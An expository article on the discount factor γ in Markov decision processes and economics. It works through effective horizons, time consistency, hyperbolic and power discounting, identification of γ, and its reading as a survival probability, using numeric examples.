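# The Discount Factor in Sequential Decision Models: What It Means and How It Sets an Agent's Horizon

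## What a discount factor is and how it changes an agent's choice

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. Economists, engineers and computer scientists use it in models where an agent makes repeated choices and each choice affects what is available later. It is usually written as γ, the Greek letter gamma. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step from now counts as 9, two steps from now as 8.1, and fifty steps from now as about 0.05. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 delay doesn't reduce how much a reward counts.

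The discount factor can change which action is best, so two agents with the same surroundings, rewards and knowledge may act differently if their discount factors differ. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the designer usually picks the discount factor, γ, by hand, and researchers still disagree about what that choice means.

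### The model behind the number

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In a warehouse, for example, the state is the stock on the shelves, the action is the size of today's order, the reward is the day's profit, and unpredictable demand makes tomorrow's stock uncertain.

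A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state. "Order 100 units whenever stock falls below 20" is a policy. To compare policies one needs a way to turn a whole stream of rewards into a single number, and the usual choice is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the current action, R₂ is the reward for the next action, and so on. R₁ has a weight of 1, so the fifth reward, which comes four steps later, has a weight of γ⁴. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy.

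Whether the sum needs a discount depends on the kind of task. An episodic task ends and restarts. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, gives chess as the typical case, where each game starts afresh and a blunder in one has no effect on the next. A continuing task has no natural end. Naik's example is a rover on Mars that hits a rock, damages a sensor, and has to work with the damaged sensor on every later trip.

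In an episodic task, the rewards of one episode have a finite sum, so γ can equal 1. In a continuing task, the undiscounted sum can be infinite. A policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step both have infinite totals, although the second is clearly better. Discounting with γ below 1 makes both returns finite. The first policy's return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), and the second's is twice that.

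The other repair is to replace the sum with the average reward, the long-run reward per step, which needs no discount factor. One computes it by weighting each state's reward by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. These shares form the policy's stationary distribution. A reward in the distant future then counts as much as a reward today. The drawback is that a good or bad start makes no difference, because any finite stretch of rewards has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps.

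### Two loops and a threshold

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use an MDP with a single decision. In state 0, the agent can go left or right. Either way, it follows a loop with no further choices back to state 0 and decides again, forever. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, while going right gives a reward of 2 after five time steps.

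That phrase is ambiguous, but this section takes it to mean that both loops take five steps, with the reward on the first step of the left loop and the last step of the right loop. The two reward streams are then 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, each repeated without end. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) uses the same example and gives average rewards of 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, which match the 1/5 and 2/5 expected from five-step loops.

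By average reward, then, right is twice as good as left. Under discounting the answer depends on γ. One trip round the left loop is worth 1. One trip round the right loop is worth 2γ⁴, since its reward is the fifth in line. Repetition multiplies both numbers by the same factor, 1/(1−γ⁵), because each new trip starts five steps after the last, so it cannot affect which loop comes out ahead. Right is better when 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, that is, when γ is above 2^(−1/4), or about 0.841. (Anyone who takes "after five time steps" to mean a weight of γ⁵ gets 0.871 instead. The argument is the same.)

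At γ = 0.8, the value of state 0 is 1.49 for an agent that always goes left and 1.22 for one that always goes right. At γ = 0.9, in the same environment, the values are 2.44 and 3.20, so going right is better. An agent with γ = 0.8 that always goes left earns half as much per step as it could, but its choice is still correct by its own criterion, which is discounted value.

At γ = 0.99, the values are 20.4 and 39.2. Multiplying them by 1−γ gives 0.204 and 0.392, which are close to the two average rewards. As γ approaches 1, comparing discounted values becomes equivalent to comparing average rewards, and in this MDP the same loop is best under both criteria at every γ above 0.841.

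The threshold depends on the problem, though. If the larger reward came 100 steps after the smaller one instead of four, with both loops lengthened to match, the threshold would be 2^(−1/100), or about 0.993. An agent with γ = 0.99, well above the threshold for the original loops, would now go left. A designer therefore needs to know how long rewards take to arrive in a given environment to judge whether γ is high enough.

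Raising γ moves an agent from quick rewards to slow ones in the case of the two loops, but not in every problem. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small episodic counterexample. The left branch of a fork gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². Going right is better only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with a lower γ goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily. An agent with a higher γ also goes left, because it gives the later loss nearly full weight. An agent with γ in between goes right because it still gives the 50 enough weight and discounts the loss more than the gain.

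The best choice can also change more than once as γ rises. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a start state with three exits. The first leads to a reward of 2 per step that begins two steps from now, the second to 10 per step that begins five steps from now, and the third to 11 per step that begins six steps from now. At γ = 0.9 the returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second exit is best. Below about 0.58 the first exit is best, and above 10/11 (about 0.909) the third is, so raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the policy. An agent that maximises average reward always takes the third exit. One that adds up only its next five rewards takes the first, for a total of 6 against 0 for each of the others.

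### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

Researchers often express γ as a number of steps, usually the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the time scale over which future rewards stay significant. The effective horizon also equals the sum of the weights on all rewards. If γ = 0.99, the weights sum to 100, the same total that an agent without discounting would give to 100 steps.

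A discount factor also has a half-life, the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much as it would now. Solving γ^k = 0.5 for k gives ln(0.5)/ln(γ). For γ near 1, this is about 69% of the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Share of total weight beyond the effective horizon | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 35% | 44 |
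| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 37% | 4,603 |

In the two-loop example, the reward on the right is twice as large and comes four steps later, so the agent is indifferent exactly when its half-life is four steps. This gives the threshold of γ = 0.841.

The fourth column shows that rewards past the effective horizon still count, although the word "horizon" suggests a cutoff. The weights from step H onward add up to γ^H/(1−γ), which is a share γ^H of the total. At the effective horizon, H = 1/(1−γ), that share is close to 1/e, or 37%, for any γ near 1. An agent can also turn down a reward inside its horizon, as the agent with γ = 0.8 does when its effective horizon is five steps and the reward of 2 in the right loop is only four steps away.

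Treating the horizon as a cutoff requires choosing how much weight to leave out. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines an ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps that leaves out at most a share ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. The last column of the table uses ε = 0.01, and its entries are more than four times the usual effective horizon.

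The same sum bounds what an agent can lose by ignoring the far future. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R_max. The rewards after step H can then add at most

R_max · γ^H/(1−γ)

to the return of any policy. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prove this and turn it round: to keep the error below ε, it is enough to look ahead (1/(1−γ)) · ln(R_max/(ε(1−γ))) steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return is 100. Estimating a return to within 1 then takes 461 steps. Stopping at the effective horizon of 100 steps could leave out as much as 36.6.

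This bound is a worst case, and the true error is often far smaller. In the two-loop example at γ = 0.9, a calculation that stops after four steps gives the right loop a value of 0. The true value is 3.20, so the error is well below the 13.1 that the bound allows. An error within the bound can still reverse a decision. Here the calculation gives the left loop a value of 1, so it wrongly favors left.

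All of these horizons are measured in steps, and a step can be any length of time. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. With daily steps, the same γ gives a horizon of 20 days. If an engineer makes a robot's control loop twice as fast and leaves γ alone, the robot's horizon in seconds is halved. To keep that horizon the same, the engineer has to replace γ with its square root.

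OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 is a large-scale example. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the horizon in seconds, as the length of a step divided by 1−γ. Each step lasted 0.133 seconds, and games could run to tens of thousands of steps. The base agent trained with γ = 0.9993, a horizon of 180 seconds. When the researchers continued training this already skilled agent with longer horizons, its win rate rose, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

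A longer horizon is not always better, however. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 items scattered over a grid and scored them by the total they collected. When the items lay in tight clusters, the best γ was 0.938, an effective horizon of about 16 steps. When the items were more spread out, it was 0.969, or about 32 steps. In another of their tasks, which had a large prize that disappeared after a time limit, agents did best with a horizon of 128 steps. These are small experiments with few random seeds, but they suggest that no single γ is best for all tasks.

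### What the number could stand for

Kaelbling and colleagues say the discount factor γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. If γ is like an interest rate, it expresses a preference for sooner rewards by whoever the rewards are for. If it is a survival probability, it describes the environment. The process has a chance of 1−γ of stopping at each step, so later rewards count for less because they may never arrive. If it is a trick, it describes nothing outside the calculation and is used because it makes a problem easier to solve or to learn.

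The formula is the same in all three cases, so which one applies depends on facts about the problem. In the warehouse example, with one step per day and γ = 0.99, the discount over a year compounds to 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, so a dollar of profit a year from now counts for less than three cents. As a preference, this would mean that the owner has an extraordinary need for cash, and as a survival probability, that the business has a 97% chance of closing within the year. Either could be true of some warehouse, and evidence could come from the owner's borrowing costs for the first or the closure rate of similar firms for the second. Neither is true of an ordinary warehouse, so the remaining reason to use 0.99 is convenience, which has to be justified by how well the resulting policy does on some other measure, such as average profit per day.

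## Since 1928: discounting as a preference for earlier rewards

In its oldest interpretation, the discount factor expresses a preference for earlier rewards. Economists included this preference in models of people and nations decades before anyone built it into machines. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, condemned the preference before including it in his equations.

### An objection and a disclaimer

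Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. His main argument gives future enjoyment the same weight as present enjoyment, because he calls discounting it "ethically indefensible" and says it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". To avoid an infinite total, he supposes that there is a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he calls Bliss, and looks for the plan that minimizes the total shortfall from Bliss, which can be finite. The resulting plan demands a large sacrifice from people alive now. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admits is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

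He then works out the discounted case anyway. At about ¾ per cent a year, or γ ≈ 0.993 with yearly steps, enjoyment today counts twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later. He insists on a constant rate because, with a varying one, generations with the same preferences could disagree. If the rate were higher for the first fifty years, people in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people in 2000 would compare them at the higher one.

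Ramsey also distinguishes discounting enjoyment from discounting money. Someone who can lend at 5 per cent is equally pleased with £100 now and £105 in a year, however patient they are. A discount on money can therefore reflect the interest rate rather than impatience.

The formula that economists now call discounted utility comes from Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that the formula was a by-product of Samuelson's attempt to measure how much satisfaction income brings. He imagined a person who receives a lump sum, earns interest on whatever is unspent, and spreads the spending to maximise a sum of satisfactions discounted at a constant rate. The pattern of spending then reveals how satisfaction depends on income. An experimenter could also find the discount rate by varying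 the interest rate until the person spends evenly over time, because the two rates are then equal.

Samuelson made only modest claims for the model. He made the rate constant "for simplicity", called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and thought the limitations of the analysis "almost certainly vitiate it even from a theoretical point of view". He did not argue that people do or should discount at a constant rate.

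### From stationarity to a constant γ

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, supplied an argument of the missing kind. He began with a ranking of consumption programs, which are endless sequences with one entry per period, and derived impatience from general conditions on that ranking. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out five:

- Continuity: a slight change to a program changes its utility only slightly.
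- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a program better or worse.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of first-period options does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two programs begin with the same consumption, one can drop that period and move everything else forward without changing which program is better.
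- Boundedness: there is a best program and a worst one.

The proof relies mainly on stationarity. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) fixed some gaps in the original proof, and its version is as follows.

If trade-offs between periods 1 and 2 do not depend on later consumption, then by stationarity the same holds for periods 2 and 3, for 3 and 4, and so on. By a standard theorem, the value of a program can then be written as a sum, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, where each period may still have its own function.

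Now put the same extra period in front of two programs. Each old first entry moves to period 2, so V₂ evaluates it, V₃ evaluates the old second entry, and so on. Stationarity requires the ranking to stay the same. The sum V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … must therefore rank programs exactly as V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … does. Two sums of this kind can always agree only if they differ by a change of unit and zero point. So V₂ is some multiple γ of V₁, V₃ is the same multiple of V₂, and the pattern continues. With u for V₁, the value of a program is

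u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

Suppose 9 units of satisfaction now are as good as 10 units next period. Then 9 units next period are as good as 10 units in two periods. Since 8.1 units now are as good as 9 units next period, they are also as good as 10 units in two periods.

The last step is to show that γ is below 1. The value of receiving the same thing forever equals the value of receiving it today plus γ times the value of receiving it forever. If γ were 1, the value of receiving it today would be zero, whatever it was, which contradicts sensitivity. If γ were above 1, the far future would dominate. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on a preference.

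Average reward satisfies stationarity but violates sensitivity, since no single period's reward changes the average. HET Website makes the ethical argument that a planner who gives no weight to any single period could destroy one generation for tiny gains that last forever. This is a serious reply to Ramsey, but it supports only choosing some γ below 1, not a particular value, since 0.999999 satisfies every condition as well as 0.9 does.

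### When plans come apart

The conflict Ramsey saw between generations can also arise within one person. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that in general someone who makes the best plan today will not follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

An agent that discounts hyperbolically gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1+d). Psychologists and economists have used weights of this shape to describe human choice, and such weights can also arise when the process has an unknown risk of stopping. The table compares this agent with one that has γ = 0.9 when each can choose between a reward of 10 at step 5 and a reward of 15 at step 7.

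| Step at which the agent compares | Hyperbolic: 10 at step 5 | Hyperbolic: 15 at step 7 | γ = 0.9: 10 at step 5 | γ = 0.9: 15 at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 5.90 | 7.17 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 8.10 | 9.84 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 12.15 |

At step 0, the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the reward of 15. From step 3 on, it prefers the reward of 10, although it has learned nothing new. The agent with γ = 0.9 prefers the 15 at every step, because the later reward is always worth 1.5γ² times as much as the sooner one. An agent with γ below about 0.816 would prefer the 10 at every step.

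Consider a choice between a reward at step 5 and one at step 7. At step 0, the choice depends on the weight at delay 7 divided by the weight at delay 5, and at step 5 it depends on the weight at delay 2 divided by the weight at delay 0. For a plan made earlier to remain preferred later in every such case, each extra step of delay must shrink the weight by the same factor γ, so the weight at delay d is γ^d. Strotz proves this in continuous time, and adds that he has given no reason why a person should discount this way.

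People whose discount weights aren't exponential keep abandoning their plans if they don't notice that their preferences change over time. Strotz calls these people spendthrifts. People who do notice can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him up, or choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

Consistency over time is a weaker requirement than stationarity. Strotz might value champagne more on 26 September because it is his birthday. That extra value is tied to the date and does not change as the date approaches, so it gives him no reason to change his plans, but it violates stationarity. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* uses cases like this to argue that stationarity has no intuitive appeal of its own.

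*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) relates stationarity and time consistency to a third property, time invariance, which means that a person judges rewards by their distance from the present in the same way on every date. Any two of these properties imply the third. Halevy tested students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, then chose again some weeks afterwards. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. A constant γ therefore describes many people poorly, and present bias is not the only reason.

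A program that always weights rewards by delay in the same way is time invariant, so it is guaranteed to keep to its plans only if those weights come from a constant γ.

### Patience that grows with age

A designer can also give up time invariance and keep consistency. Power discounting gives the reward at step t a weight of t^(−β), where β is above 1 and t is counted from the start of the agent's life. The weight on a given step never changes, so the agent has no reason to revise its plans, but it becomes more patient as it ages.

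Suppose an agent with β = 2 gets a single choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 four steps later. At step 1, the later reward is worth 0.08 now, so the agent takes the immediate one. At step 10, the later reward is worth 1.02, so the agent waits. Even at step 1, the agent would have planned to wait if the offer came at step 10, so its preference has not reversed. Its effective horizon, the sum of all remaining weights relative to the present one, is roughly t/(β−1) steps, which for β = 2 is about the agent's age.

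In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested several discount functions on AIμ, a theoretical agent that knows its environment and maximises expected discounted reward. They approximated this agent with a tree search that samples possible futures. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, the far-sighted policy collected a total reward of 33,000 and the short-sighted one 792.

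With a constant γ, the agent took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and the large one when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it wavered between them. Under one hyperbolic setting, it never set off along the path, because at every step it planned to take the small reward once more before leaving. Under power discounting with β = 1.01, it was short-sighted for about 100 steps, then mixed short-sighted and far-sighted behaviour, and finally pursued only the large reward. It earned 15,412 and always followed the plan it had made one step earlier.

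The theory predicts these patterns, but the published weights don't explain when they appear. With β = 1.01, the horizon is already about 100 steps at the start. At step 1 the prize is worth about 164, compared with 10 for six small rewards, so an exact planner would set off at once. With a constant γ, an exact planner would switch at about γ = 0.36, yet this agent was still short-sighted at 0.4. Steeper hyperbolic discounting also made the agent more far-sighted, when it should have made it less so. The approximate search probably caused at least some of these discrepancies. The experiment illustrates procrastination and growing patience, but it is weak evidence about how long an agent with these weights would stay short-sighted.

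### A discount that depends on what the agent does

Hyperbolic and power discounting change how weights depend on time. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the discount depend on the state and the action. Pitis considers preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The paper assumes that these preferences don't depend on the date or on past events, and then adds seven axioms.

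Four of the axioms come from the standard theory of choice under risk. Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A (asymmetry). Someone who prefers neither A to B nor B to C does not prefer A to C (negative transitivity). Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, preserves their order (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse (continuity). Together, these four axioms guarantee a numerical utility U whose expected value ranks all gambles over prospects.

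The remaining axioms concern time. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions requires that policies that behave identically from a state are equally good there. Dynamic consistency requires that the ranking of future policies is the same just before an action as just after it. Horizon continuity requires that, as the switch from one policy to another is delayed further, the utility approaches that of never switching.

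By dynamic consistency, utility before the action and expected utility after it rank all continuations in the same way. Two utilities that agree on all gambles can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. The constant plays the part of a reward R and the multiple that of a discount Γ:

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and Π the policy from then on. Γ need not be the same everywhere, whereas Koopmans's stationarity requires a single factor regardless of what comes first.

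The difference matters for a walker on a cliff who can follow a low, middle or high path forever, or jump down one level at a time, but never climb. Staying low forever is worth 100, staying high 50 and staying in the middle 0. From the middle, jumping at once is worth 80, and jumping one step later 70. From the high path, descending at once is worth 70, and starting one step later 60. With a fixed γ, one step in the middle must have a reward of 70 − 80γ, and one step on the high path 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, so the model ranks staying in the middle forever above staying high forever, even though staying high is worth more. A discount of 0.875 for staying in the middle and 0.5 for staying high fits all the values.

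Γ can exceed 1 for a while. Suppose a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, where the best continuation is worth 80. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a Γ of 1.2, the utility of trying to stay there is 182.5, which is finite because the walker is almost certain to slip eventually.

A designer can still get the best behaviour with a fixed γ. For any γ in [0, 1), Pitis constructs an "optimizing MDP" by setting the reward of each action to its utility under optimal continuation, minus γ times the expected optimal utility of the next state. The original optimal policy is optimal in this MDP, and its values equal the true utilities. Inferior policies can still be ranked in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, and this matters for learning agents because they may never find the optimal policy.

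### Why behaviour often cannot reveal γ

Since the construction works for every γ below 1, an observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell which γ produced it. In the two-loop example, an agent with γ = 0.9 goes right because going right has a value of 3.20 and going left has a value of 2.89, given the best choices afterwards. An agent with γ = 0 that receives immediate rewards of 3.20 for going right and 2.89 for going left always makes the same choice, although it gives later rewards no weight.

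Economists call this an identification problem. Different models predict the same observations, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the defining challenge of econometrics, whereas engineers typically take the objective as given. An engineer who set γ knows its value, but anyone who has to infer an agent's goals from its actions still faces the identification problem.

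Choices between single dated rewards don't determine the discount rate either. Fievet cites a 1982 result by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein that many discount rates fit the same preferences, each with its own utility function. For example, suppose a payment of x has utility x and γ = 0.9. Changing the utility to x² and γ to 0.81 ranks dated payments the same way, because each new discounted value is the square of the old one.

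Choices between whole streams can distinguish these two scoring rules. For example, one option might pay 10 now and 10 next period, and the other only 14 now. The first rule scores the two payments higher, 19 to 14, while the second scores the single payment higher, 196 to 181. This is why Bleichrodt and colleagues can prove that γ is unique, given a ranking of a rich enough set of streams. An observer of one agent in one environment rarely has such a ranking.

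Changing the environment can help tell the two agents apart. If the larger reward in the right loop came 100 steps after the smaller one, the agent with γ = 0.9 would switch to the left. The agent with γ = 0 would keep going right, provided its immediate rewards stayed the same. The test depends on this assumption about rewards, which behaviour alone cannot confirm. Samuelson's experiment uses the same logic, since changing the interest rate changes what a person gains by waiting but not the satisfaction from spending a given amount.

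### Whose preference it is

We can reasonably call γ an agent's preference if, with the rewards held fixed, a single value of γ predicts the agent's choices as delays and options change. An exact AIμ planner would pass this test by construction. The approximate planners of Lamont and colleagues acted more short-sightedly than their discount weights implied, so the γ in a program's code does not always describe how the program acts.

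γ expresses the designer's preference only if the designer would accept less total reward to get it sooner. OpenAI's Dota 2 researchers lengthened the horizon and judged the result by win rate. A late win counted as much as an early one, so γ was a training setting rather than their preference. A warehouse owner who discounts profits at the bank's interest rate may also have no preference for earlier enjoyment, in which case γ reflects a market price rather than anyone's preference.

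When the agent acts for other people, the designer's preference may be the wrong one to use, even if it is sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) report a suggestion by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that Ramsey expressed a personal discount rate in a private talk and rejected discounting only as public policy. The two positions are compatible because a person may discount their own future without having the right to discount someone else's.

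People with different discount factors also cannot get a constant factor by averaging their weights. For γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the averaged weights give a factor of 0.945 for the first step of delay and about 0.989 for the fifty-first. An agent that reapplied these weights at every step would abandon its plans much as a hyperbolic one does. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, note that group preferences cannot be stationary unless one member dictates them. Group preferences can be time consistent if the group gives up time invariance, for instance by fixing the averaged weights to calendar dates at the start. The agent would then grow more patient with age, so no constant γ would describe it.

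## Since 1953: discounting as the chance that the process stops

An agent that does not mind waiting can still have good reason to discount later rewards, because the process that produces them may stop first. This interpretation of the discount factor goes back to a paper on games that could end at any step.

### Games that end by chance

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, analysed a two-player game with a finite number of positions. In each position, both players choose a move at the same time, and one pays the other an amount that depends on the position and the two moves. Chance then decides whether the game ends and, if not, which position comes next. The probability of ending also depends on the position and the moves but is always above zero.

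That last condition keeps the totals finite. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, writes M for the largest possible payment and s for the smallest stopping probability. The game reaches its second step with probability at most 1−s, its third with probability at most (1−s)², and so on, so neither player can expect to win more than

M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s

If payments never exceed 5 and the game always has at least a 10% chance of ending at each step, the expected total payment is at most 50. This bound comes from the same sum that bounds a discounted return, with 1−s in place of γ, where s is the minimum chance of ending.

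In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley values each position at what the players can secure from the current payment plus the values of the possible next positions, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it. Those probabilities add up to less than 1 because the game may end, so future payments count for less without a separate discount factor. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* describes a later class of games that never end, in which a player's score is their average payment.

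Later authors usually replace Shapley's table of stopping probabilities with a single rate. In *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) use a constant rate λ, equal to 1−γ, which they say can represent either the players' impatience or the probability that the game stops after each stage. They add that Shapley had already noted the more general case. The constant γ therefore simplifies Shapley's model, in which the players' moves affected how long the game lasted.

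### Why survival and discounting give the same number

Suppose a process gives an agent a reward R₁, then either continues, with probability γ, or stops for good. If it continues, it gives R₂, and then has the same chance of stopping again. The agent adds up the rewards it receives without discounting them.

It receives R₁ for certain. It receives R₂ only if the process survives once, which has probability γ, and R₃ only if the process survives twice, which has probability γ². In general, the reward k steps away arrives with probability γ^k. The expected total is

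R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

which is the discounted return from a process that never stops. If the rewards are themselves random, the same argument works with their expected values, provided that stopping is independent of the states and actions that produce them. Without that independence, one cannot multiply the chance of survival by the expected reward.

If every reward is 1, the total is the number of rewards the agent collects before the process stops. The average of this number is 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon. Individual runs vary a lot around that average. At γ = 0.9 the average is 10, but 10% of runs stop after the first reward, about half have stopped by the seventh, and 35% continue past the tenth. Rewards beyond the effective horizon also carry 35% of the total weight.

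In the two-loop example, an agent that always goes right has a discounted value of 3.20 at γ = 0.9. If the process instead has a 10% chance of stopping after every step, the same agent collects 3.20 on average without any discounting. In 34% of runs it collects nothing, because the process stops before the first reward of 2 arrives. An agent that always goes left averages 2.44 but always collects at least 1. The equivalence holds for expected totals but not for the spread of outcomes. Someone who dislikes risk could reasonably go left when γ is a survival probability, even if they would go right when γ expresses a preference for earlier rewards.

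The same result follows from a change to the MDP. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give it as Proposition 5.3.1 of Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. One adds an absorbing state, meaning a state that the agent can never leave, and gives it a reward of zero. Then one multiplies every original transition probability by γ and sends the remaining 1−γ to the new state. Without any discount, the value of a state s in the enlarged model is

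V(s) = R + γ · E[V(s′)] + (1−γ) · 0

where R is the reward for the current action and s′ is the next state if the process survives. Since the last term is zero, this is the usual equation for a discounted value, and every policy has the same value in both models.

*Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2010) describes a variant in which the player receives a single payment when the game stops, with the amount set by the last state. The process stops exactly k steps from now with probability γ^k(1−γ), so the expected payment is the discounted return times 1−γ. In the two-loop example, this product approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1 because the stopping time spreads over so many trips round the loop that each of the loop's steps is almost equally likely to be the last.

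If γ is a survival probability, it should match how often the process stops, which an engineer can check against data. OpenAI's base Dota 2 agent used γ = 0.9993, which would mean that games end after about 1,400 steps on average. Real games could run to tens of thousands of steps, so γ did not match their actual length.

A designer can also count the risk twice. If a simulator's episodes already stop with probability 0.1 per step and the designer discounts with γ = 0.9 to represent the same risk, a reward k steps away has a total weight of 0.81^k. The effective horizon drops from 10 steps to about 5.

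### When the stopping rate is unknown

A constant γ also assumes that the agent knows the risk. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, express the risk as a hazard rate λ, the rate at which a process that is still running stops. (Attia and Oliu-Barton use λ slightly differently, for the probability of stopping within one step.) If the hazard rate is constant, the process survives for a time t with probability e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ). A rate of 0.1 per step gives γ ≈ 0.905.

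Now suppose the rate is constant but the agent doesn't know it. For each possible rate, the chance of survival to time t is e^(−λt), and the agent has to average these chances according to how plausible it finds each rate. Fedus and colleagues credit Sozou (1998) with working out the case of an exponential belief, in which low rates are the most plausible and the average rate is k. The average chance of survival is then

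∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic weight, and it arises here without any impatience.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use gamma distributions to represent a wider family of beliefs. Each distribution has a shape α₀ and a second parameter β₀, and its mean rate is α₀/β₀. The weight on a reward at time t becomes 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀. Sozou's case has α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 1/k. If the mean stays fixed, a larger α₀ represents a more confident belief and brings the weights closer to those for a known rate. The table compares three agents that all expect a rate of 0.1.

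| Time t | Weight if the rate is known | Weight with α₀ = 2, β₀ = 20 | Weight with α₀ = 1, β₀ = 10 (Sozou's case, k = 0.1) | Expected rate after surviving to t, Sozou's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.082 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.028 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

The agent with an exponential belief gives a reward at time 100 about 2,000 times the weight that an agent with a known rate gives it. Most of that weight comes from the possibility that the process is very safe. Dangerous processes have almost certainly stopped by then, so a process still running is probably safe. The last column shows this as a falling expected rate, which Schultheis and colleagues give as α₀/(β₀ + t).

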